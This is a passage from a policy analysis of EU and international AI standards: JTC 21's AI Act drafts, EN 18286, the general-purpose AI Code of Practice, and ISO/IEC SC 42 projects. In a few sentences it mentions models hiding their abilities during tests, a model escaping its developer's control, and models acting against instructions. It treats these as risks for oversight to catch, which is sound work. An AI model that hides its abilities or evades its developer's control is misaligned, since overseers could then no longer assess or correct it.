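Some of the delay came after the experts finished drafting. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 completed the risk management draft in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before the enquiry, which opened about five months later. Outsiders who missed the working group's discussions can still approach Commission officials during that interval.

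### The October 2025 shortcuts

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. JTC 21 would form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. It would also publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote, and keep the enquiry comments for the next version.

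Both measures arguably weaken consensus. Working group members normally debate a clause while writing it, but under the new arrangement they receive a nearly finished text "for information and final comments", when the drafting group has little time to revisit earlier decisions. National bodies lose even more influence when the committee skips the formal vote. They used to be able to vote yes at enquiry, attach criticisms and see how the committee responded before voting again. Without the second vote, a yes at enquiry may be final, with any criticisms left for a later edition.

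CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and that they consulted the EU-recognised stakeholder organisations. They add that every draft still goes to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. So anyone who could comment before still can, but CEN and CENELEC don't address the complaint about what happens to the comments. Skipping the vote also looks less temporary than they suggest, because CEN's general procedure now leads to direct publication unless a committee chooses otherwise.

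The standards bodies promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next edition immediately after publication. If it does, an expert who missed the first edition could join the revision within months.

### How EN 18286 reached the Official Journal

The quality management draft was the first test of the shortcuts. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies. ETUC reports that the draft failed both of CEN's voting requirements, because too few countries voted in favour and those countries represented too small a share of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments.

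The prospect of direct publication may have contributed to this result. A country with a serious criticism had more reason to vote no if a yes meant that its criticism would have to wait for the next edition. But the draft may also have been weak, and a single vote isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The project editor then proposed an answer to each comment, and members who disagreed could ask the working group to reconsider. The group set aside 2 to 6 March in London for these requests. The editor's first answer carries a lot of weight because it stands unless someone objects in time. JTC 21 handled the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in the same way. The editor's answers went out in December 2025, and members had until 4 January to request changes, so experts who were away over Christmas could easily have missed the deadline.

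A draft that fails its enquiry can't use the shortcut, so the revised draft presumably needed another ballot. CEN and CENELEC approved the revised text on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records. Citation came 349 days after the enquiry started and about three months after approval.

Annex ZA of EN 18286 links the standard's clauses to the legal requirements of Article 17, and Arthur Cox confirms that the presumption of conformity applies to those requirements. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management and reporting serious incidents, among other things, and to set out who is responsible for each part.

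The presumption doesn't extend to Articles 9 to 15. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Following EN 18286 lets it show that it has a proper procedure for testing accuracy, but not that the software is accurate enough to meet Article 15. To show that, it must wait for another standard or present its own evidence.

EN 18286 applies to every industry and is part of a larger set of standards (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). JTC 21 also held an enquiry, open until 12 February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. But according to ETUC, the committee doesn't intend that standard to be harmonised under the AI Act.

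### Where the other drafts stand

In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed most of the remaining requested standards as under development. The table gives the latest dated event for each, drawn from national records and the enquiry dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. Some drafts may have advanced since, so it is worth checking the committee's work programme before acting on a row.

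| Draft | Subject | Latest dated event | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; forecast publication 30 March 2027 | Formal vote, unless the committee publishes directly |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026; forecast publication 30 May 2027 | Formal vote, unless the committee publishes directly |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition for comment dated January 2027 | Enquiry |
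| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period closed 7 October 2026 | Formal vote, unless the committee publishes directly |
| Part 4 of 18229 | Accuracy | Listed as a new project in August 2026 | Enquiry |
| Part 5 of 18229 | Robustness | Listed as a new project in August 2026 | Enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 | Formal vote, unless the committee publishes directly |
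| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Enquiry |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 | Enquiry |

The last column assumes that drafts already sent to enquiry passed. If one failed, the committee would have to revise it and hold another ballot, as happened with EN 18286. Enquiries usually last twelve weeks, so those on risk management and cybersecurity should have closed around 30 July, and the one on logging around 20 August.

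National comment periods are a poor guide to the European enquiry dates. DIN (2026) took comments on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November, long after the European enquiry should have ended. It had opened comments on the quality management draft in February, a month after the European vote closed. But Lithuania's comment period for the cybersecurity draft ran from 15 May to 14 July, within the expected European window. An outsider should therefore ask the national committee when it will vote, and send comments well before then.

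JTC 21 also developed ISO/IEC 24970 jointly with SC 42. ETUC expects it to support the Act's logging requirement (Article 12), at least in part, if the Commission assesses it favourably. The standard could therefore be an exception to the general rule that improving an ISO text has no direct legal effect in the EU, but its content is already fixed.

The split of EN 18229 into five parts has left a gap in the draft risk management standard that even a late entrant could point out. The draft that went to enquiry makes part 1 a binding reference under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but part 1 now covers only logging. Unless the committee adds references to parts 2 and 3, a company could follow the risk management standard without having to apply the requirements on transparency and human oversight. A comment proposing this change would need only a line of replacement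 text and seems unlikely to meet opposition.

### Will the standards arrive in time?

This summer the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties that these standards support. Duties for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

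If the forecasts hold, and citation again takes about three months, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in early July 2027 and the logging standard around the start of September. Companies would then have about five months to adapt to the risk management standard, and about three to adapt to the logging standard, before the first set of duties applies. Another delay like the one these drafts have already had would use up that time.

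The drafts that haven't reached enquiry have even less time. At the pace of EN 18286, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. The standards on bias, datasets and conformity assessment therefore seem unlikely to be cited by then. To be cited by 2 August 2028, they would have to enter enquiry by 19 August 2027, which looks achievable.

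This should lower T in the formula for anyone who wants the standards to guide companies' first efforts to comply. It also makes the committee more likely to drop a disputed clause, because taking three months to settle an argument could make the standard miss the deadline.

Both forecast publication dates fall after the request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it or replace it again. An extension might change only the date, but a new request would bring a new consultation, in which outsiders could ask for subjects that JTC 21 currently has no mandate to cover.

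### Strong force over a narrow set of systems

Once cited, these standards will have more force than almost any other AI standard, but their limited reach is a weakness. The listed high-risk uses are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems mainly by the purpose their provider has stated. The Commission also resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly.

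Training a frontier model is not on the list. If a frontier developer sells a system that helps control an electricity grid, the developer must manage that system's risks and protect it against attack. But the standards for high-risk systems would not cover the company's training of the underlying model, its researchers' internal use of the model, or its sale of the same model as a coding assistant. In the formula, these drafts have a high F and a low R.

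The cybersecurity draft comes closest to addressing a risk that matters for frontier models. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* describes its subject as the security of high-risk systems over their life cycle, including measures against vulnerabilities specific to AI. Article 15 of the Act names several such vulnerabilities, including attacks that corrupt training data and attacks on confidentiality. Some of the measures could also make a frontier model harder to steal. However, a well-resourced thief would probably target the developer's own servers, which the standard wouldn't cover unless they were part of a high-risk system.

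The other drafts offer less. The bias draft covers only bias that a system's provider or user didn't intend. The datasets draft measures qualities such as completeness and representativeness, and a collection of dangerous biological data could score well on both. Logging would help investigators after an accident, and human oversight could help prevent one if operators have the means and time to intervene.

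### Could the risk definitions spread to frontier models?

The risk management draft has the best chance of influencing frontier developers indirectly. If the Commission later asks JTC 21 for standards on general-purpose models, the experts will probably start with definitions their colleagues have already agreed on. iTeh Standards has an English preview of the draft online.

Standards bodies do reuse definitions from earlier documents. JTC 21 took the draft's definitions of "risk" and "harm" from a general ISO and IEC guide on safety, and its definition of "risk management file" from the standard for medical devices.

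Several parts of the draft would be useful in a standard for frontier models. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include interaction with other AI systems, and a note adds that misuse can be intentional. Under the same definition, a standard for frontier models would require developers to consider users who deliberately ask for help with a weapon, if they could reasonably foresee such requests. The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with a separate process for the overall risk that remains after all safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers often left their thresholds unexplained, so this requirement could change the practices of even leading companies.

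The whole approach probably would not transfer. It starts from a system's intended purpose, as with a medical scanner, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes its developer never listed. It also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probability that a model escapes its developer's control. A company could give a rough range, but an auditor would struggle to tell whether it was wrong.

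The draft's definition of "state of the art" could weaken a standard for frontier models. The draft defines the term as generally accepted good practice, with a note that this doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are experimental, so a developer could cite the note as a reason to leave them out. The draft also lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. If another committee copied that clause, a developer could set a lax limit, document it carefully and still comply.

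The Commission might also object to applying definitions written for high-risk systems to the most capable general-purpose models, because the Act has a separate concept of "systemic risk" for those models. It objected to the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 on similar grounds. JTC 21 might then adapt the definitions, as it did when it added interference with fundamental rights to the definition of "harm" and removed damage to property as a harm in its own right.

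The risk management draft should therefore get a persistence value only slightly above 1, which is too low to justify months of committee work on a text that has already been through enquiry. It might justify a day or two of work to make sure the note on intentional misuse stays in the text, because without it a company could more easily argue that it wasn't responsible for deliberate abuse.

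## European rules for general-purpose models

JTC 21's drafts barely cover the training of frontier models, which the AI Act regulates through a separate set of duties. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard supports them. Companies can rely on a voluntary code of practice instead. In Europe, the code and the documents that interpret it are therefore the texts most likely to change what frontier developers do.

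### The duties and who has them

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists four more duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Releasing such a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

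The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed this would cover only 5 to 15 providers. Their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or also consider models' capabilities. Otherwise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may have to spread its attention over many companies that pose little extra risk.

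### What the safety chapter adds

The code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security deals with systemic risk. That chapter contains ten commitments, starting with a written framework for managing the risks. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

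For each of these risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A model might reach one tier when it can guide a biology student through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, and the company must estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require.

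| Subject | Main commitment | Where the company keeps discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Use state-of-the-art tests that bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could | Choosing the tests |
| Mitigation | Proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Setting the criteria and the margin |
| Security | Protect the model from insiders and from groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million | Deciding whether to prepare for stronger attackers, such as states |
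| External assessment | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Judging who is qualified and what access they need |
| Incident reports | Report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Judging whether the model was involved, since the clock starts when the company becomes aware of it |

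Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see examples as well as the company's summary of its results.

The chapter applies during training and to internal use, unlike the standards for high-risk systems. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points in development, but they only have to complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market. A company could therefore use a model internally for months without a full assessment, provided the lighter tests raised no concerns.

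### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

Signing brings practical benefits. For signatories, the European Commission focuses enforcement on whether they follow the code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from March 2025, notes that the Commission also takes commitments under a code into account in enforcement. Other providers must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and model access. Meta did not sign, so it may still have to use the code as a benchmark.

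The code does not, however, create a presumption of conformity, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. It is also hard to tell how much signing has changed what companies do. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its work matched the code. This suggests the company takes the code seriously, but not that it adopted any particular safeguard because of the code.

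### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, and the Commission can order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine providers that break the rules.

The first requests for information went out within a month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers and followed the process first-hand.

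The sources also disagree about what the Office asked. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. According to Mondaq, the requests to those 30 or so companies concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data, while a separate set, sent to companies the Commission has not named, covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler supports Mondaq's version, since it also describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier developers had to answer questions on safety.

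A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with this. It is less certain whether the office could evaluate models from several developers at once. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said in 2025 that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. In the formula, F should be fairly high for a clear commitment in the code, but there is too little enforcement history to justify a very high value.

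### The missing standardisation request

Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request harmonised standards "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", which gives the Commission some room to wait.

In November 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the European Commission was holding back standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the Code of Practice first. Companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* had given August 2027 or later as the date for the standards.

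No request, preparatory work or JTC 21 project on systemic risk was publicly known by December 2026. In May, the European Commission described the standards under development as specific to high-risk systems. Its 2026 priorities for general-purpose models concerned procedural rules, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Preparations could still have begun in private, and an early project could have gone unnoticed because CEN and CENELEC had paused registering unrelated proposals.

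The clearest early sign would be the stakeholder consultation that must come before a request. A project on the energy used to develop general-purpose models would not be such a sign, because European Union law provides for that work separately and it has little to do with severe risks.

Even if the Commission requested a standard soon, a usable one would probably not be ready before 2030. Almost three years and five months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal. At that pace, a request sent on 1 January 2027 would lead to a first citation in late May 2030. This estimate may be optimistic, since EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to be cited.

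### Who interprets the code in the meantime

The code's text is fixed until its next revision, but the AI Office and the signatories are still working out what many of its terms mean. They do much of this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Its meeting on 27 March 2026 covered forecasts of risk tiers and harmful manipulation. The July meeting covered how companies can learn about risks from how people use a released model (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

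That meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might accept more risk because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A loose clause could cancel the commitment to proceed only when the risks are acceptable. If two companies can each cite the other's latest release as justification, both can keep lowering their safeguards. A researcher could propose requiring a company to first show the AI Office evidence that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability and that the company's own release would add little risk.

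The Commission also publishes studies on individual commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, released on 28 October 2026, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws up a checklist based on legal analysis and practices from other safety-critical industries. The code divides the responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One way to comply is to give monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The study is not binding, but a company that ignores its regulator's checklist may have to explain why.

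The code of practice may be a better place than a harmonised standard to address company resources, a weak point in the safety frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared. The code requires management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the Commission's criteria for the high-risk standards discourage clauses on a company's competence or resources.

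| Place | Who can take part | What an outside researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories and the AI Office; others need one of them to present their work | Forecasts of when models will reach a tier, tests for manipulation, conditions for marginal-risk clauses |
| Commission studies | The authors; others can send them evidence or try to win a future contract | Working practices from aviation or nuclear power, with records of how they failed |
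| AI Office workshops | Usually people the Office invites | Draft criteria for evaluators, sample access agreements |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Evidence of a new risk or a safeguard that fails |
| Guidelines | Commission staff, with outside comments if they hold a consultation | Definitions tested on realistic borderline cases |
| Review of the code | The AI Office and signatories; others if the Office opens the process | Replacement text and evidence that the current measure fails |

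The scientific panel offers a way to influence signatories without changing the code. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information that the panel or the AI Office publishes or sends them. If a researcher convinces the panel that models can now hide their abilities during a certain kind of test, every signatory may have to consider the finding.

Researchers can also produce evidence by testing the models. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may suit people who have information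 but no access to the models.

The European Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should take place by July 2027. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted independent experts to contribute to reviews, though in less depth than during the original nine months of drafting. Each signatory can decide whether to sign an updated version, which gives developers bargaining power, so a researcher proposing a stricter measure should try to find at least one signatory that already follows it.

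### What an auditor would need

External evaluation is a good test of how far the code is from an auditable standard. Suppose a company hires a laboratory to find out whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The laboratory has 20 business days but gets only the public version, which refuses most dangerous requests. The laboratory also earns a quarter of its income from that company.

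The code's wording on evaluations is too loose for an auditor to say with confidence whether the company has met its commitment. The code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". It also requires that evaluators not depend financially on the company, but doesn't specify what share of income counts as dependence.

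A standard would have to settle these points. The figures below are examples, not recommendations from the code.

| Requirement in the code | What the standard could add |
|---|---|
| No financial dependence | A limit of 20% of income from one developer over three years, with rules for counting grants and free computing |
| Significant expertise in the risk | Minimum experience for each type of risk, and a trial on a model whose dangerous abilities are already known |
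| Adequate access | A list of model versions and tools to provide, with a log of when each one worked |
| Adequate time | A minimum number of working days, counted from the first day of full access |
| An early search for evaluators | Where and when to advertise, and what records to keep of replies and refusals |

The last row closes a possible loophole. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, although it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing could therefore set unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. Records of the offers and replies would help an auditor check whether this had happened.

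The AI Office has already held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results. A standards committee could start from that report.

The standard should also cover what happens after the test. Signatories must describe whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed, but a single vague paragraph might satisfy this requirement. A requirement to answer each serious finding in writing would be easy to audit. The company would not have to agree with the evaluator, so an audit could confirm that a proper evaluation took place without establishing that the model was safe.

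### Should standards come early?

European standardisation is slow, which is a strong reason to start work on a standard now. If the Commission waits until it has finished testing the code, the first standard may arrive well after 2030. A cited standard would also give companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, a reason to follow the same rules, because doing so would earn them a presumption of conformity. Developers also could not change the standard's requirements by withdrawing a signature.

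But that presumption would also protect a developer that followed a weak standard. The code offers no such protection, so weak wording in a standard could leave people less safe than vague wording in the code.

The code defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond accepted best practice. If JTC 21 reused the weaker definition from its risk management draft, the standard would require less than the code does.

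Waiting also gives the AI Office time to learn from companies' answers and reports, which should show which measures work and which ones companies interpret too loosely. The code went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. Moving the work to JTC 21 would make it harder for outsiders to follow, at least until the Commission and the standards bodies act on the European Ombudsman's call for more transparency.

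The Commission can request standards for different subjects at different times, since some are ready sooner than others. It could soon request standards for evaluators' qualifications, the format of incident reports and basic security controls. The code is already quite specific about security, with measures such as 256-bit encryption for stored models and access checks at least every six months. Risk tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk should stay in the code for longer, because there is less agreement on how to measure them and a bad threshold could do more harm.

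Even a narrow request would take experts away from JTC 21's overdue drafts for high-risk systems, and the Commission might cite this as a reason to refuse. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times) reports a plan for an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide strategic direction, which could eventually help set such priorities. Until the Commission decides, a researcher can write detailed requirements for external evaluation and offer them to the AI Office for the 2027 review. If the Commission later requests a standard, the same text could serve as a first draft.

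## International standards from ISO, IEC, ETSI, IEEE and ITU

A researcher who has written requirements for external evaluators could also offer them to SC 42, because evaluators need the same access and time to test a model wherever its developer is based. An ISO or IEC standard reaches more countries than a European one, but its value depends on how likely a government, a large customer or another committee is to adopt it.

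### How SC 42 is organised

SC 42 had 31 participating countries and 16 observers in December 2020, according to ISO, and its membership has since grown by almost half. ISO names ANSI as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Diab has led the committee since it began. The full committee meets twice a year. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended the April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

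Ten groups write the drafts, half of them jointly with other committees. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, listed these convenors in November 2024, and some may have changed since:

| Group | Subject | Convenors |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Paul Cotton (Canada) |
| WG 2 | Data | David Boyd (United States) |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | David Filip (Ireland) |
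| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Fumihiro Maruyama (Japan) |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | Ning Sun (China) |
| JWG 2 | Testing, with the software engineering committee | Adam Smith and Stuart Reid (both UK) |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Shusaku Tsumoto (Japan) |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety, with IEC SC 65A | Riccardo Mariani (Italy) |
| JWG 5 | Language processing, with the terminology committee | Lauriane Aufrant (France) and Avashlin Moodley (South Africa) |
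| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment, with ISO's committee on that subject | Martina Paul (Switzerland) and Graeme Drake (Australia) |

A convenor runs the group's meetings, so it helps to work through a national body that is close to the convenor. For the testing standards, that body is BSI. Someone who wants a standard against model theft should also look to SC 27, the sister subcommittee of SC 42 that handles information security. SC 42 set up a group in 2019 to coordinate with SC 27 and was still renewing it in 2023.

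ISO lists 26 liaison organisations with access to the whole committee, including Consumers International, the OECD and the European Commission. Three more, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, take part only in working groups. None of the 29 is a frontier developer or a government AI safety institute, although developers can send staff through national bodies. A safety organisation could apply for working-group status and cite the law centre as a precedent.

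SC 42 also holds free public workshops twice a year, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 credits them with starting several projects. Speaking at one would take only a day or two and is a way to find out whether any country would back a proposal.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and leaves open

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 설명*, a guide from Snowflake, a certified data company. A company must decide which of its activities the management system covers, make senior managers responsible, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct failures. An annex adds controls on nine topics, including impact assessments, data and suppliers. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned web guide, counts 38 controls. A company doesn't have to apply every control, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that lists which ones apply and why.

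Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. To keep its certificate, the developer must have a process for assessing this risk, follow it and record the result. The standard does not specify how much help is too much, which test to use or when to delay a release. Two developers could make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both pass their audits. The standard also has no technical security controls and, as AI Era notes, leaves these to ISO/IEC 27001.

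The company also chooses what the certificate covers. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A frontier developer could likewise certify its products but not the research in which it trains new models. Anyone who cites a certificate as evidence of safety should check its scope first.

Early ISO/IEC 42001 certificates deserve some extra caution. ISO (2025) published its requirements for the bodies that audit against the standard in July 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had obtained their certificates. General rules for certification bodies already existed, so those audits still had some value, but the auditors had no agreed rules specific to AI. BSI (2025) became the first certifier to gain UK accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2025.

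Estimates of how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate come from companies that sell related services. ISMS.online estimated fewer than 500 for early 2026, and NovelVista about 350 for mid-2026. The two figures are compatible, but ISMS.online also calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading candidate for a harmonised standard under the AI Act, which is wrong now that the Commission has cited EN 18286. Even 500 certificates would be little more than 1% of the number that ISO/IEC 27001 had in 2017.

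Many organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 don't develop advanced models. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* names Changi Airport as one, and Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* describes the certification of Dubai's financial centre. So uptake among frontier developers must be much lower than the certification totals suggest.

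An expert who wants to add a control, such as one requiring written release criteria, will probably have to wait because, according to AI Era, SC 42 planned no amendment or revision for 2026. ISO and IEC's new system of stability dates starts in May 2027, so the months before then are a good time to ask national bodies for an early date.

### Eight projects that could matter for severe risks

The table covers the six SC 42 subjects that passed the inventory's first filter, with the testing series split into its three most relevant parts. The dates are estimates based on ISO's 24- and 36-month tracks and its 36-month limit for reaching the approval stage. Under that limit, even a project with an unknown start date must reach the approval stage by July 2029 if it was already under way in July 2026, unless the committee obtains an extension.

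| Project | Content | Last known stage | Estimated date | Most likely official user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 | Published by about May 2027 | Industrial safety regulators |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Preparatory stage, April 2025 | Published between April 2027 and April 2028 | EU AI Office |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing text-generating systems | Approved, with a working group draft | Published between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Singapore's IMDA |
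| 25870 | Data for incident reports | In development, July 2026 | Final vote by July 2029 | Authorities that receive reports |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | In development, July 2026 | Final vote by July 2029 | Texas courts, through a legal defence |
| TS 22440 | Functional safety | In development, July 2026 | Final vote by about July 2027 | Industrial safety regulators |
| 42105 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Final vote by about July 2027 | Probably none in the EU |
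| 42007 | Certification schemes | In development, July 2026 | Final vote by about late 2027 | Accreditation bodies |

No regulator has promised to use any of these texts. The last column shows only where each has the best chance.

### Testing and red teaming

The 42119 series adapts established software testing to AI. ISO published part 2, an overview, on 3 November 2025, 21 weeks after opening its final ballot on 9 June (ISO, 2025). That interval is a useful guide to how long the last steps might take for the other parts. Estonia's standards catalogue does not link part 2 to any EU directive or regulation.

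At that pace, part 3 would appear by late May 2027 even if its ballot opened on the last day of 2026. ISO (2026) describes it as guidance on checking AI systems with methods such as formal proof and simulation. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a vote in April 2022, and the ".2" in the current draft's number suggests a second attempt at final approval. A newcomer has almost no chance of changing part 3.

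Part 7 is probably still open. ISO describes it as guidance on red teaming for any kind of AI, from identifying risks to planning and running the attack. Guidance contains no requirements, so an auditor can't fail a company for not following it. That may be appropriate for now, since NIST thought in 2024 that red teaming might need more scientific work first.

Part 8 will contain requirements as well as guidance. According to ISO, it covers systems that generate text from written prompts, and it treats safety as part of quality. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* shows that the plan to build on part 7 was already in the proposal. A method that researchers get into part 7 as advice could therefore become a requirement in part 8, which is a reason to follow both.

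The scope of part 8 leaves out much of what makes recent models dangerous. It would cover a model that drafts an email, but probably not one that logs in to a mail server and sends it. "Safety" could also end up meaning little more than avoiding offensive answers. An expert could propose that testers check whether the model helps with weapons, using a version with the fewest safeguards, as the EU code of practice recommends.

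Singapore proposed part 8, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) co-hosted the April 2026 meeting that considered it. If any regulator adopts the text, IMDA will probably be first. The EU's AI Office could also consult parts 7 and 8 when judging whether a company's tests are state of the art, but the code doesn't require it to.

### Incidents, physical equipment and certification

ISO/IEC 25870 may be the easiest of these projects to make useful. Signatories of the EU code must report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Authorities need to specify what data these reports should contain, and companies would prefer to fill in one form instead of several.

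If a report has no field for recording that an incident happened during internal use, or that a model acted against its instructions, nobody will be able to count such cases. Adding a field takes a company little effort, so an expert who proposes one should meet less resistance than one who proposes a limit on what models may do. However, the title refers to "AI system incidents", and a narrow definition of "system" could exclude a model still in training, so the definition is worth checking before working on the fields.

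TS 22440 grew out of a technical report that SC 42 approved as a project in April 2020. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. In the second case, a separate shut-off could limit the damage if a model adjusting the valves in a chemical plant makes a bad decision. The partner committee, IEC SC 65A, is responsible for IEC 61508, so other industries may well copy TS 22440.

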